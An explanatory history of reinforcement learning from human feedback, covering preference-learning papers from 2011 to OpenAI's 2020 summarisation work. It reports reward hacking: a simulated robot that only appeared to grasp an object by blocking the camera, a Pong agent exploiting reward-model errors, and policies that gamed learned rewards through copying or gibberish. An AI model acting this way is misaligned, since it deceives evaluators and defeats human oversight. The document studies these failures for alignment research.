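Over the next three years, researchers tried to make the expert's job easier. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) kept the 2011 loop but changed how the robot chooses what to demonstrate. A few rankings can fit many sets of weights, and the earlier method picked one of them. APRIL takes the whole range into account and chooses the demonstration expected to lead to the best result after the expert has answered.

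Suppose two sets of weights are equally plausible, and both give the best demonstration so far a score of 0.4. A cautious candidate scores 0.5 under both. A risky one scores 0.9 under one and −0.3 under the other, an average of 0.3. But if the expert dislikes the risky candidate, the robot can go back to the earlier demonstration, which scores 0.4. The expected result of showing the risky candidate is (0.9 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.65, compared with 0.5 for the cautious one, so APRIL shows the risky candidate. The full calculation is intractable with hundreds of states, so Akrour and colleagues used an approximation.

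They compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's demonstration of the task. APRIL matched it after about 15 rankings on both Mountain Car and the cancer problem, even though each ranking supplied only one yes-or-no answer. They again used a rule to do the ranking. For the cancer problem, the rule preferred the treatment with the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity, the kind of trade-off that Cheng and colleagues had refused to make.

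Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, thought that judging whole demonstrations was too much to ask of an expert. Their expert instead compares two short clips that start from the same state. The clips are usually ten steps long, or a few seconds of riding in a bicycle task. They presented this method at a conference at Lake Tahoe on 3–6 December 2012. Five years later, Christiano and colleagues also asked people to choose between short segments.

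Wilson and colleagues learned a policy directly, without a reward function. They assumed that the expert has a target policy and prefers the clip that looks more like it. If one clip is at a distance of 2 from what the target policy would do and the other is at a distance of 3, their model gives the expert an 84% chance of picking the closer one. The chance approaches 50% as the clips become equally close. The algorithm uses the answers to work out which policies are plausible, and it can then ask about situations in which those policies disagree. This took far fewer questions than asking at random. The answers came from an "automated expert", a program that had a hand-designed target policy and made occasional random errors.

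*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) dealt mainly with human error. In its model, a user always picks the better demonstration if it is better by more than a threshold δ, and becomes less reliable as the difference shrinks below δ. If δ is 0.5 and one demonstration is better by 0.1, the user picks it with a probability of (0.5 + 0.1) ÷ (2 × 0.5), or 60%. The computer isn't given δ, so it has to allow for a range of values.

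The width of this range matters. In a simple grid world, simulated users made more mistakes when the computer underestimated their competence, because it learned more slowly and kept showing them poor demonstrations, which are hard to tell apart. With the new method, a pole-balancing task took two comparisons on average, the bicycle task 15, and the grid world 30.

Akrour and colleagues also taught Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall, to reach a target posture such as raising a hand. Nao needed ten comparisons when there were 13 possible states and 24 when there were 20. They do not say who compared the robot's attempts. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag describe building a controller through direct interaction with a human expert and testing it in simulation and on a small robot called the e-puck, so people may well have supplied some of the judgements.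 In all of these papers, a computer program acted as the expert for the simulated tasks.

### Counting from 2011

The loop that Akrour and colleagues described in 2011 closely resembles the one OpenAI used for ChatGPT and, unlike TAMER, has a separate policy. Its return estimate covers a whole trajectory, so the expert sees the consequences of the robot's actions, whereas TAMER's trainers had to foresee them. If RLHF means learning an objective from comparisons and then optimising a policy for it, the 2011 paper contains the complete idea.

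Neither paper from Athens reports any human judgements, although TAMER already had human trainers in 2008. This is a serious gap in the evidence that the method works. It matters less for dating the start of reinforcement learning from human feedback, since Akrour and colleagues clearly proposed that a human expert should do the ranking.

The features are a bigger problem. The method builds its states from raw sensor data, so it seems unfair of Busa-Fekete and colleagues to write that the features capture important background knowledge about the task. But the histogram does limit what an expert can teach. It records how long the robot spent in each state but not the order, so it can't express a preference for picking something up before delivering it. Akrour and colleagues themselves blamed this kind of description for the slow progress in the grid world. It wouldn't work for language, because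 "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same histogram of words and would get the same score. Finer states don't solve this, and their number grows exponentially with precision, which is the method's main limitation according to the 2011 paper. The maze and arena experiments give no evidence that the approach could have scaled to a chatbot without a reward model that learns its own features.

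The 2011 method seems to count as reinforcement learning even though it used an evolutionary search, because it improved a policy by trial and error against a learned score. Akrour and colleagues described it at the time as a variant of inverse optimal control, another name for inferring an objective from behaviour. A year later, in *APRIL*, they called it preference-based reinforcement learning and treated direct policy search as one branch of the field. Requiring a more conventional algorithm seems too strict, but it would move the date to 2014, when *Programming by Feedback* used policy iteration, a textbook method, to maximise a utility learned from comparisons.

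Akrour and colleagues credit Brochu and colleagues with the first version of such a loop, in 2007, a year before TAMER. Users compared pairs of computer-generated images, an algorithm learned their preferences, and the program proposed another image. But the program searched for one good image and had no policy for responding to different situations. Even a chatbot that gives one reply per prompt needs such a policy.

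RLHF from comparisons therefore began at the Athens conference. If RLHF requires a learned objective, Cheng and colleagues' method doesn't qualify, but the date stays the same because both groups presented there. ChatGPT was released eleven years, two months and 25 days after the conference opened on 5 September 2011.

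## 2017: deep reinforcement learning from human preferences

In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). It described a version of the 2011 loop in which a deep neural network replaced the weighted sum that had scored the robot's behaviour, and people made the comparisons. The researchers trained simulated robots to run and agents to play Atari games using people's choices between pairs of short video clips. Such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying someone to judge all of it would cost too much, so the researchers aimed to cut the amount of feedback by several orders of magnitude.

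### Three processes at once

The method keeps a policy and a reward model, both neural networks, and updates them through three processes that run side by side:

1. The policy acts in its environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. A program picks pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories and shows them to a person as clips one to two seconds long. The person chooses the better clip, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell".
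3. A learning algorithm fits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

The policy keeps training while the person is still answering, whereas the robot in the 2011 loop had to wait for the expert's ranking.

The reward model keeps changing while the policy trains on it, so Christiano and colleagues used policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy towards actions that bring more reward and work fairly well when the reward shifts. For the Atari games they chose advantage actor-critic (A2C), which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from a situation and makes an action more likely if it turns out better than that. For the robots they chose trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far one update can move the policy. With TRPO, they also adjusted a small bonus for varied behaviour so that the policy would keep exploring as the reward model changed.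 Proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm OpenAI later used for ChatGPT, is a simpler descendant of TRPO.

### From choices to rewards

The reward model predicts a reward for every moment of a clip. Call the sum for the first clip R₁ and the sum for the second R₂. The method turns them into a probability:

P(the person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) ÷ (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. If the rewards add up to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, the probability that a person prefers the first is exp(2) ÷ (exp(2) + exp(1)), or about 0.73. Sums of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one will beat the other.

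Christiano and colleagues then allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. The probability in the example becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.71.

The allowance makes little difference here but a large one when the choice is obvious. If the sums differ by 10, the plain formula gives the worse clip about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being chosen, so one careless click would force a big correction to the reward model. With the allowance, that chance never falls below 5%, however large the difference. In 2014, Akrour and colleagues had instead assumed that the user made no mistakes once the difference passed a threshold.

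To fit the reward model, the algorithm minimises the cross-entropy loss, summed over all comparisons:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ × log P(clip 1 preferred) + μ₂ × log P(clip 2 preferred)]

The values of μ record the person's answer: 1 and 0 for the first clip, 0 and 1 for the second, and ½ each for a tie. The algorithm discards pairs marked "can't tell". In the example, the loss is −log 0.71, or 0.35, if the person chooses the first clip as predicted, and −log 0.29, or 1.23, if they choose the second. In the second case, the algorithm would lower the predicted rewards in the first clip and raise them in the second.

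The correction applies to every frame of a clip. If an agent shoots an enemy ship halfway through the preferred clip, the frames before the shot also get a higher reward. Over thousands of comparisons, the frames that appear more often in preferred clips end up with higher rewards.

*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for such methods, points out that the formula assumes the teacher errs in a particular way. Real people may err in other ways, and a reward model fitted on the wrong assumption can get their preferences wrong. The 10% allowance covers random mistakes but not a consistent bias, such as always preferring the faster robot.

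Comparisons help with the positive circuits that Knox and Stone found in 2012, where an agent avoids the goal to keep collecting praise. Someone choosing between clips can't express general encouragement, and the algorithm shifts the predicted rewards so that they average zero. Christiano and colleagues also stopped episodes from ending early, much as Knox and Stone did in their 2013 maze, but for a different reason. If an attempt ends whenever the robot falls over, the robot can learn that falling is bad without any human feedback.

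### Choosing which clips to show

The method trains an ensemble of reward models, usually three, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and averages their normalised predictions to get the reward for the policy. To choose which pairs of clips to show the person, it draws ten times as many as it needs, uses each model to predict the person's choice, and selects the pairs on which the predictions vary most.

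Suppose the three models give the first clip of a pair a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred. At most one of these estimates can be right, so the answer is likely to correct the others. If all three models give it a 50% chance, they rate the clips as about equally good, and an answer would probably change the models little.

This rule was cruder than that of APRIL, which in 2012 estimated how much better the robot would do once it had the expert's answer. Christiano and colleagues found that in some tasks their rule did worse than picking pairs at random. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) says the ideal question is the one with the greatest expected information gain, and calls finding it an important research challenge.

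### Eight robot tasks

The first tests used eight tasks in a physics simulator. In five, a robot had to move to the right; in one, an arm had to reach a dot; and in two, the robot had to keep one or two poles upright. Each task came with a reward function, which Christiano and colleagues hid from the agent and used only to measure how well it did.

Agents trained with 700 comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the real reward. Agents did slightly better than those trained on the real reward when they learned from 1,400 comparisons made by a program that always picked the clip with more real reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was higher for behaviour that usually leads to reward, so the agent got useful guidance earlier.

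Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot that did significantly better with human feedback, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips where it stood upright.

These results are less solid than they look. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, while the others are averages of five. One of the researchers gave the feedback for two of the eight tasks, and paid contractors gave the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* includes the contractors' instructions, which told them exactly what to look for. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they had to prefer the clip in which its centre moved further to the right, and break ties by its height. People following such instructions are applying a formula that already exists. The tests therefore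 show that a network can recover a known objective from people's choices, but they give little evidence about goals that nobody can write down. Christiano and colleagues also acknowledge that the formulas were simple enough for a simpler reward model to have worked.

### Seven Atari games

The Atari games were a harder test because the reward model had to work from the picture on the screen. It received the last four frames at low resolution, with the score blacked out so that the model couldn't use it. Contractors played each game for five minutes, then made 5,500 comparisons per game.

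| Game | Result compared with ordinary reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Matched it or came close with 3,300 comparisons from the program |
| Seaquest | Nearly matched it with the program's comparisons, but learned more slowly |
| Qbert | Nearly matched it with the program's comparisons, but never beat the first level with human ones |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Improved substantially, but never matched it even with the program's comparisons |
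| Enduro | Beat it with human comparisons |

In most games, training on people's answers worked about as well as training on the same number of answers from the program, or slightly worse. Often it worked about as well as training on 40% fewer of the program's answers. By that measure, 5,500 human comparisons were about as useful as 3,300 perfect ones. Christiano and colleagues blamed labelling errors, disagreement between contractors and the contractors' uneven pace of work. In Qbert, the short clips may have been too confusing to judge.

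Human judgement helped in the racing game Enduro, where the score depends on overtaking other cars. An agent that drives at random hardly ever overtakes, so ordinary reinforcement learning has almost nothing to learn from. People rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and the agent gradually learned to overtake.

DeepMind's announcement of the work, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), was blunter about the failures than the paper. It said the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games such as Qbert and Breakout.

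The contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average, so each experiment with human feedback needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. The preprint puts the cost of an Atari run at about $25 for computing and $36 for 5,000 comparisons at the US minimum wage. It concludes that reducing the number of comparisons further would gain little. By 2017, the price of human judgement was therefore no longer an obvious obstacle to the method, at least for games.

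### The backflip and the fake grasp

Christiano and colleagues also taught agents three behaviours for which the simulator had no reward. The Hopper robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, a two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800, and a car in Enduro learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. Training each robot took less than an hour of human time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that Hopper meanwhile practised for about 70 simulated hours.

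These experiments are the most relevant, since the method is meant for tasks without a reward function. They are also the least controlled, because the researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged the results by watching videos.

The preprint says it is unclear how anyone could write a reward function for such behaviour, but OpenAI's post includes one for the backflip, a single formula combining the robot's rotation, height and speed. The team took two hours to write it, and the resulting flip was much less elegant than the one learned from comparisons. Using comparisons therefore saved about an hour and gave a better backflip, which is a useful result but a smaller one than the preprint claimed. The conference version calls the behaviours "hard-to-specify" instead.

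Two failures foreshadowed the later history of RLHF. In one, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, and the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept the ball going back and forth indefinitely. Leike and colleagues explained that an agent whose feedback stops early later reaches situations the reward model was not trained on. If the model overestimates the reward there, the agent learns to seek them out. Fresh comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour correct the estimate, which is why the three processes run together.

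New comparisons don't help if the person judges them wrongly. OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the evaluators approved. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The fix depended on someone seeing what had gone wrong, which the method doesn't guarantee.

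### What was new

The authors wrote that others had considered the basic approach before, and that their own algorithm follows the one in Akrour and colleagues' 2012 and 2014 papers. They took the way of asking for feedback from Wilson and colleagues, but dropped the requirement that both clips start from the same state. They described their key contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning and to much more complex behaviour. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* also describes the paper as extending earlier preference-based methods to deep reinforcement learning.

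The preprint and the conference version describe the earlier work differently:

- On Akrour and colleagues, the preprint explains that they worked with four degrees of freedom or small sets of states, and with a reward that was linear in hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues cut this for the conference and wrote only that their own tasks were much more complex.
- On Wilson and colleagues, the preprint doubts whether the method could work with real people. The conference version just says that nobody had tested it with them.
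- On TAMER, the preprint mentions that it learns a reward function, but in much simpler settings. The conference version adds that it learns from ratings instead of comparisons, and that the trainer has to watch the agent as it acts.

The conference version also leaves out the comparison with Elo ratings and the cost estimate. Both versions say that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, but the abstract in the conference proceedings says about 0.1%. The Atari settings fit the figure of less than 1% better. Each comparison covers two clips of 25 steps, so 5,500 comparisons cover at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps in a training run, or 0.55%.

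None of these differences affects the method or the date. Both versions credit the loop to others, so the argument that RLHF began in 2017 can't depend on the loop being new.

A better argument is that the 2017 reward model learned from raw images which features mattered, whereas the 2011 method depended on a histogram of sensor states. Engineers could therefore apply the 2017 method to a new kind of data by changing the network, without first working out how to describe good behaviour in numbers.

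Like the earlier method, the network was limited in how it could account for the order of events. It scored a clip by adding up the rewards for each moment, and in Atari each reward depended on only four frames, about a quarter of a second of play. Over longer stretches, the order of events didn't affect the score unless the picture itself showed what had happened earlier. Christiano and colleagues knew this and suggested a network with memory for such cases. A chatbot's reward model avoids the problem because it processes the whole reply before scoring it.

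Christiano and colleagues also had people with no knowledge of the algorithm make the comparisons, which provided evidence that the Athens papers lacked.

The researchers also compared training the reward model on comparisons with training it on scores. Comparisons worked much better in the robot tasks, but neither method was consistently better in the Atari games. The scores in this test were the exact rewards from the simulator, so it doesn't show how well human ratings like TAMER's would have worked. The researchers used comparisons mainly because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

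### Proposing the method for alignment

Another reason to start the count in 2017 is the work's concern with AI safety. Christiano and colleagues opened their paper with the danger that a system will maximise its reward without doing what people want. They linked this to recent concerns about misalignment between human values and the objectives of AI systems, and argued that being able to communicate people's actual objectives would be a significant step towards addressing those concerns. OpenAI and DeepMind both announced the work as safety research, and The Register reported it that way on 13 June in *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017). Christiano later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021).

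The TAMER and 2011 papers had other aims. Cheng and colleagues came closest when they objected to putting a made-up number on a patient's death, because Christiano and colleagues also worried about badly chosen rewards. But Cheng's group was concerned with designing a particular treatment policy, and didn't present preferences as a way to keep powerful AI systems under control.

A method can be invented years before anyone proposes it for alignment. To measure how long a machine learning technique takes to reach a product, we should count from its invention. But to measure how long a safety proposal takes, we should arguably count from when somebody proposed the technique for safety, because that is when people began to develop it for that purpose. By that standard, TAMER's date is irrelevant even if TAMER was the first RLHF.

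But if the purpose sets the date, the 2017 paper may not be early enough. Christiano had been writing about related ideas for years.

### Approval-directed agents, 2014

In 2014 Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which estimate how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and take the action with the highest estimate. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* restates the idea as picking the action *a* that maximises V(*a*), which is how good the agent's operator would consider *a* upon reflection.

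Christiano argued that a mistake in an agent's design should be easier to notice and fix if the agent does only what its overseer would approve of. Such an agent has no reason to resist correction or hide the problem from its users, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal does.

TAMER chose where to put a Tetris piece in the same way, but without the long reflection. Christiano also sketched a version that learns from examples of the overseer's ratings, which is even closer to TAMER, though he was less comfortable with it than with the others. So the 2014 proposal gave a reason to build such agents but no new method for building them.

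In how it is rewarded, ChatGPT is closer to Christiano's 2014 idea than the 2017 method is, although its training is based on that method. ChatGPT gets one score for each reply. The robots of 2017 maximised predicted reward over a long stretch of time, with a discount factor of 0.995, so a reward 200 steps away still counted for more than a third of its value. That is closer to the goal-directed behaviour that Christiano had been looking for an alternative to.

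Christiano also noticed a problem with approval. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, while its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, the agent will drive across, because that is the best action 99 times out of 100. Comparisons have the same problem, because they record which option was better but not that the worse one was fatal.

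The main reason not to start the count here is that nobody could have built the system from the description. Christiano explained how the agent would work by assuming a black box that could already do the hard part, such as answering any question about what the overseer would say.

### Semi-supervised reinforcement learning and "Concrete Problems", 2016

Two proposals from 2016 have a stronger claim to be precursors of the 2017 method. Christiano described semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent sees its reward in only some of its attempts but must learn from all of them. If the reward is a person's judgement, this is the same problem that the 2017 method solves, which is how to train an agent without a person judging every attempt.

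In June 2016, Christiano, Dario Amodei and four others included the problem in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a research agenda of practical questions about accidents in machine learning. Under the heading of scalable oversight, they asked how people could supervise a system while checking only a small part of what it does. One approach they listed was to train a model to predict the reward and use its predictions wherever the real reward is missing, and they pointed to earlier work that had done this with human feedback. Christiano and Amodei also co-wrote the 2017 paper, which cites the agenda, and Leike and colleagues recommended the agenda to their readers as background.

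"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed a learned reward model for safety in June 2016, a year before "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", which usually gets the credit. Anyone who counts from the first public proposal of the central idea for this purpose has good grounds for choosing the earlier date. But the 2016 paper offered the idea as one of several research directions. It included no comparisons between clips, no rule for turning people's choices into rewards, and no results to suggest that the approach would work with the small amount of feedback people can give.

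The 2017 paper identified misalignment as the problem and tested a method for dealing with it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) expanded on that proposal. It outlined a research direction for creating agents that behave as the user intends, and made the case for alignment at much greater length than the 2017 paper had, so one could also argue for a later date.

The best starting date for RLHF as an alignment technique is 2017, because that year's paper is the earliest of these works to give both the purpose and a complete method that another team could build. This choice favours ideas that had already survived some testing. Many alignment ideas first appear as informal posts like Christiano's, and anyone using RLHF to estimate how long such an idea will take should add the two and a half years or more between his 2014 proposal and a working system.

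Christiano and colleagues posted the preprint on 12 June 2017, about half a year before presenting it at NeurIPS in Long Beach, California. Counting from the preprint, RLHF took five years, five months and 18 days to reach ChatGPT.

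## 2019 and 2020: language models trained on human preferences

OpenAI applied the 2017 method to language models in two papers. The first, from September 2019, describes nearly everything that ChatGPT's training later involved, but the model's summaries were mostly sentences copied from the source. OpenAI fixed this in the second paper, from September 2020, and people preferred the new summaries to ones that humans had written. Whether RLHF for language models began in 2019 or 2020 depends on whether one counts the first attempt or the first clear success.

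### Writing as a series of actions

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started with a version of GPT-2, a general language model that OpenAI had trained on text from the web. This version had 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Such a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

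Each token therefore counts as an action, and the text so far is the situation. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole continuation. If the model gives "He" a probability of 0.2, then "smiled" 0.1, then a full stop 0.3, the probability of "He smiled." is 0.006. The reward model scores the continuation only after it is complete.

Labellers saw a prompt with four continuations and picked the best, so they had to read the prompt only once to judge four texts. The reward model started as a copy of GPT-2, and Ziegler and colleagues fitted it with the 2017 formula, extended from two options to four. If the four continuations score 2, 1, 0 and 0, the predicted chance that a labeller picks the first is exp(2) ÷ (exp(2) + exp(1) + exp(0) + exp(0)), or 61%. Ziegler and colleagues then rescaled the scores so that text from the original GPT-2 had a mean score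 of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

### The penalty for leaving the original model

A reward model fitted to a few thousand choices is reliable only for text that resembles what the labellers read. In one test, Ziegler and colleagues let GPT-2 maximise an automatic happiness score with nothing to hold it back, and it wrote strings such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". To prevent this, they subtracted a penalty from the score:

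R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) ÷ ρ(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the continuation and r is the reward model's score. The original model writes y with probability ρ(y|x), and the policy in training writes it with probability π(y|x). The penalty grows as the policy becomes more likely to write y than the original model was, and β sets the penalty's strength.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the prompt describes three people walking up to the counter of a police station. The policy writes "He smiled and waved them in", which scores 1.5. The original model would write this sentence once in 10,000 attempts, and the policy writes it once in 1,000. The ratio is 10 and its natural logarithm is 2.3, so the total is 1.5 − 0.1 × 2.3 = 1.27.

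A string of happy words scores 3. The original model would write it once in a trillion attempts, but the policy has learned to write it once in 100. The ratio is ten billion, its natural logarithm is about 23, and the total is 3 − 0.1 × 23 = 0.7. The ordinary sentence has half the score but a higher total. If β were 0.03, the total would be 1.43 for the ordinary sentence and 2.31 for the string, and the policy would learn to produce the string. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts.

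The optimal policy for this objective multiplies the original model's probability for each continuation by exp(r ÷ β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. If one continuation scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other increases by a factor of about 2.7 when β is 1, and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

The logarithm in the penalty, averaged over text the policy generates, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, measured in nats. For two of their tasks, Ziegler and colleagues set a target divergence and had a program adjust β by up to 2% at a time to reach it. Their target was 10 nats when training for happy text. Over a continuation of 24 tokens, a divergence of 10 nats means that a typical token is about 1.5 times as likely under the policy as under the original model.

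The penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is reliable. It also discourages the policy from writing the same high-scoring sentence every time, since that would give the sentence a far higher probability than the original model did. Labellers judged only whether a continuation was happy, while the penalty kept it coherent and on topic.

A bug showed how well this last part worked. A change to the code reversed the reward, so GPT-2 was trained to produce the continuations labellers would like least, but it was still trained to write natural language. The labellers' instructions told them to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon responded to every prompt with sexually explicit text in fluent English. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

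Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from Jaques and colleagues, who had used it in reinforcement learning on sequences, with rewards based on music theory in 2017 and for dialogue in 2019. It had not previously been used in learning from comparisons.

### Happy stories and copied summaries

In the first two tasks, GPT-2 continued excerpts from books, and labellers from the company Scale AI picked the happiest continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. After GPT-2 was trained on 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. They also preferred its happy continuations 77% of the time to those of a model trained on an automatic score for positive language, which Ziegler and colleagues had built from Amazon reviews. Training on 20,000 comparisons instead of 5,000 brought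 no clear improvement.

The other two tasks were summaries. One dataset consisted of Reddit posts whose authors had added their own short summary after the letters TL;DR, for "too long; didn't read". The other consisted of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons for each and asked labellers to compare the resulting model's summaries with several alternatives:

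| Alternative | Reddit: labellers preferred the trained model | News: labellers preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on human-written summaries, then trained on comparisons | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

Ziegler and colleagues were worried by how easily their model beat human writers. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time for news. The copying was selective. The model took its first three words from the start of the post in 28% of all Reddit summaries, but in only 0.2% of those where the post opened with a greeting such as "hi". But the original GPT-2 also skipped greetings, so the human comparisons may have taught the model only to copy.

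A sentence copied from an article usually stays true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found the copying model accurate in 26 from one and 29 from the other. The model fine-tuned on human-written summaries was accurate in only 8 and 19, respectively. It paraphrased badly, often swapping names or merging separate events. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, so copying was the easiest way to please them.

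This doesn't explain why they also preferred copied sentences to summaries by humans. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers only checked for copying, which is quick. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) acknowledged that the model had matched the labellers' preferences, and that these did not always match the researchers' own. When choosing the best of four texts, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with the labellers only about 40%. Random picks would have agreed 25% of the time.

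Ziegler and colleagues had labellers compare samples of the policy's latest writing while it trained, and refitted the reward model 19 times during training. This made careless labelling hard to correct, because some of a worker's answers might already have shaped the reward model by the time Scale's checks identified that worker as careless. A bug in any part also stopped the whole system. The team decided to collect comparisons in batches in future.

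### What changed in 2020

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues carried out that plan in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They sent labellers a large batch of comparisons, retrained the reward model on everything collected so far, trained a new policy, and used the new policy's summaries in the next batch. Labellers didn't have to answer within minutes, which left time to check the work.

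The researchers also kept in much closer contact with the labellers. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, sent regular feedback and tracked how often the labellers agreed with them. When choosing between two summaries, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another, so the gap between the two groups had closed. The 77% isn't directly comparable with the 2019 figures, because guessing between two summaries already gives 50% agreement.

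Before collecting any comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned their language model on the Reddit users' own summaries. The policy and the reward model both started from this fine-tuned model, and the penalty measured how far the policy moved from it. The policy could therefore write short summaries from the start, whereas the main 2019 model had to learn to do so from its scores. The new models were also larger, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters.

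Stiennon and colleagues thus followed the three-step recipe that OpenAI later used for ChatGPT. A 2019 model, shown in the third row of the table above, had already gone through all three steps. It copied far less than the main model, in 6% of cases on Reddit, but the labellers rewarded copying and so preferred the main model.

### Better than the Reddit users

Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only been trained to imitate the users' summaries, the figure was 43%. The method produced even better summaries with a 6.7-billion-parameter model.

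The trained models wrote longer summaries than the Reddit users, and length can make a summary look more complete. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that correcting for length lowered the preference for their models by about five percentage points. With that correction, people still preferred the larger model's summaries to the Reddit users' about 65% of the time.

This is much stronger evidence than the 96% from 2019, because these labellers agreed with the researchers about what makes a good summary. But the standard was not especially high, since Reddit users write their TL;DR lines quickly and for free, and an editor's summaries would be harder to beat. Stiennon and colleagues also didn't compare their model with one trained on an equal investment in careful demonstrations, which they said would have cost too much. Their result therefore can't settle Christiano's claim that imitation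 works nearly as well as RLHF, because their imitation models learned from summaries that labellers often thought poor.

They then gave the Reddit-trained models news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, without further training. The summaries were nearly as good as the human-written ones in the dataset. The larger model also came close to a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, even though its summaries were much shorter. So the models had learned something about summarising in general. But the human-written news summaries are a weak standard. In 2019, labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to its human-written summary 89% of the time, and the better-trained labellers of 2020 also preferred the opening sentences.

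Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could optimise a policy against a reward model before its summaries got worse. They trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a weaker penalty for diverging from the starting model, and had labellers compare the results with the Reddit users' summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, the reward model's scores kept rising but labellers liked the summaries less, until higher scores went with worse summaries. The most extreme policy, which had diverged from the starting model by about 250 nats, produced frantic, misspelled pleas that barely summarised the posts.

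This failure occurred because the policy found summaries that the reward model scored incorrectly. Each summary received a single score, so the failure didn't come from adding up many ratings, as the similar one did with Knox and Stone's Mountain Car agents. The experiment shows that the penalty does more than keep the grammar tidy, since training with too weak a penalty makes the model worse by the standard it is supposed to learn.

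Even so, the reward model was a better target than ROUGE, the usual automatic measure, which counts the word sequences a summary shares with a human-written one. When the team selected summaries by ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level.

### Translation and summarisation before OpenAI

Others had trained text systems on human judgements before OpenAI's group did. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's announcement of the 2020 work, lists earlier uses in dialogue, translation, story generation and other tasks. Three projects are most relevant to the date.

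Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber published *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* in July 2017, a month after the preprint by Christiano and colleagues. Their abstract begins by calling translation a natural candidate for "reinforcement learning from human feedback". A user might rate a translation from one to five stars but won't write a better one, so the system has to improve without knowing where it went wrong. This is hard because there are about 10⁹⁴ possible twenty-token sentences and the user rates only one.

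Nguyen and colleagues simulated human ratings in this experiment instead of collecting them. They started from BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with a reference translation, and distorted the score in three ways. They rounded it to imitate star ratings, so that 0.37 became 0.4 on a scale with steps of 0.2. They added random noise matched to real ratings of 7,200 sentences, and they shifted the scores to imitate raters who are too harsh or too kind. Translation models that had already learned from example translations still improved with these distorted scores.

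Nguyen and colleagues used advantage actor-critic, the algorithm from the 2017 Atari experiments. Its estimate of the expected rating resembles a reward model, but every translation still needed its own rating, so the method saved no human effort. Despite the name, the method lacks the learned objective that distinguishes RLHF.

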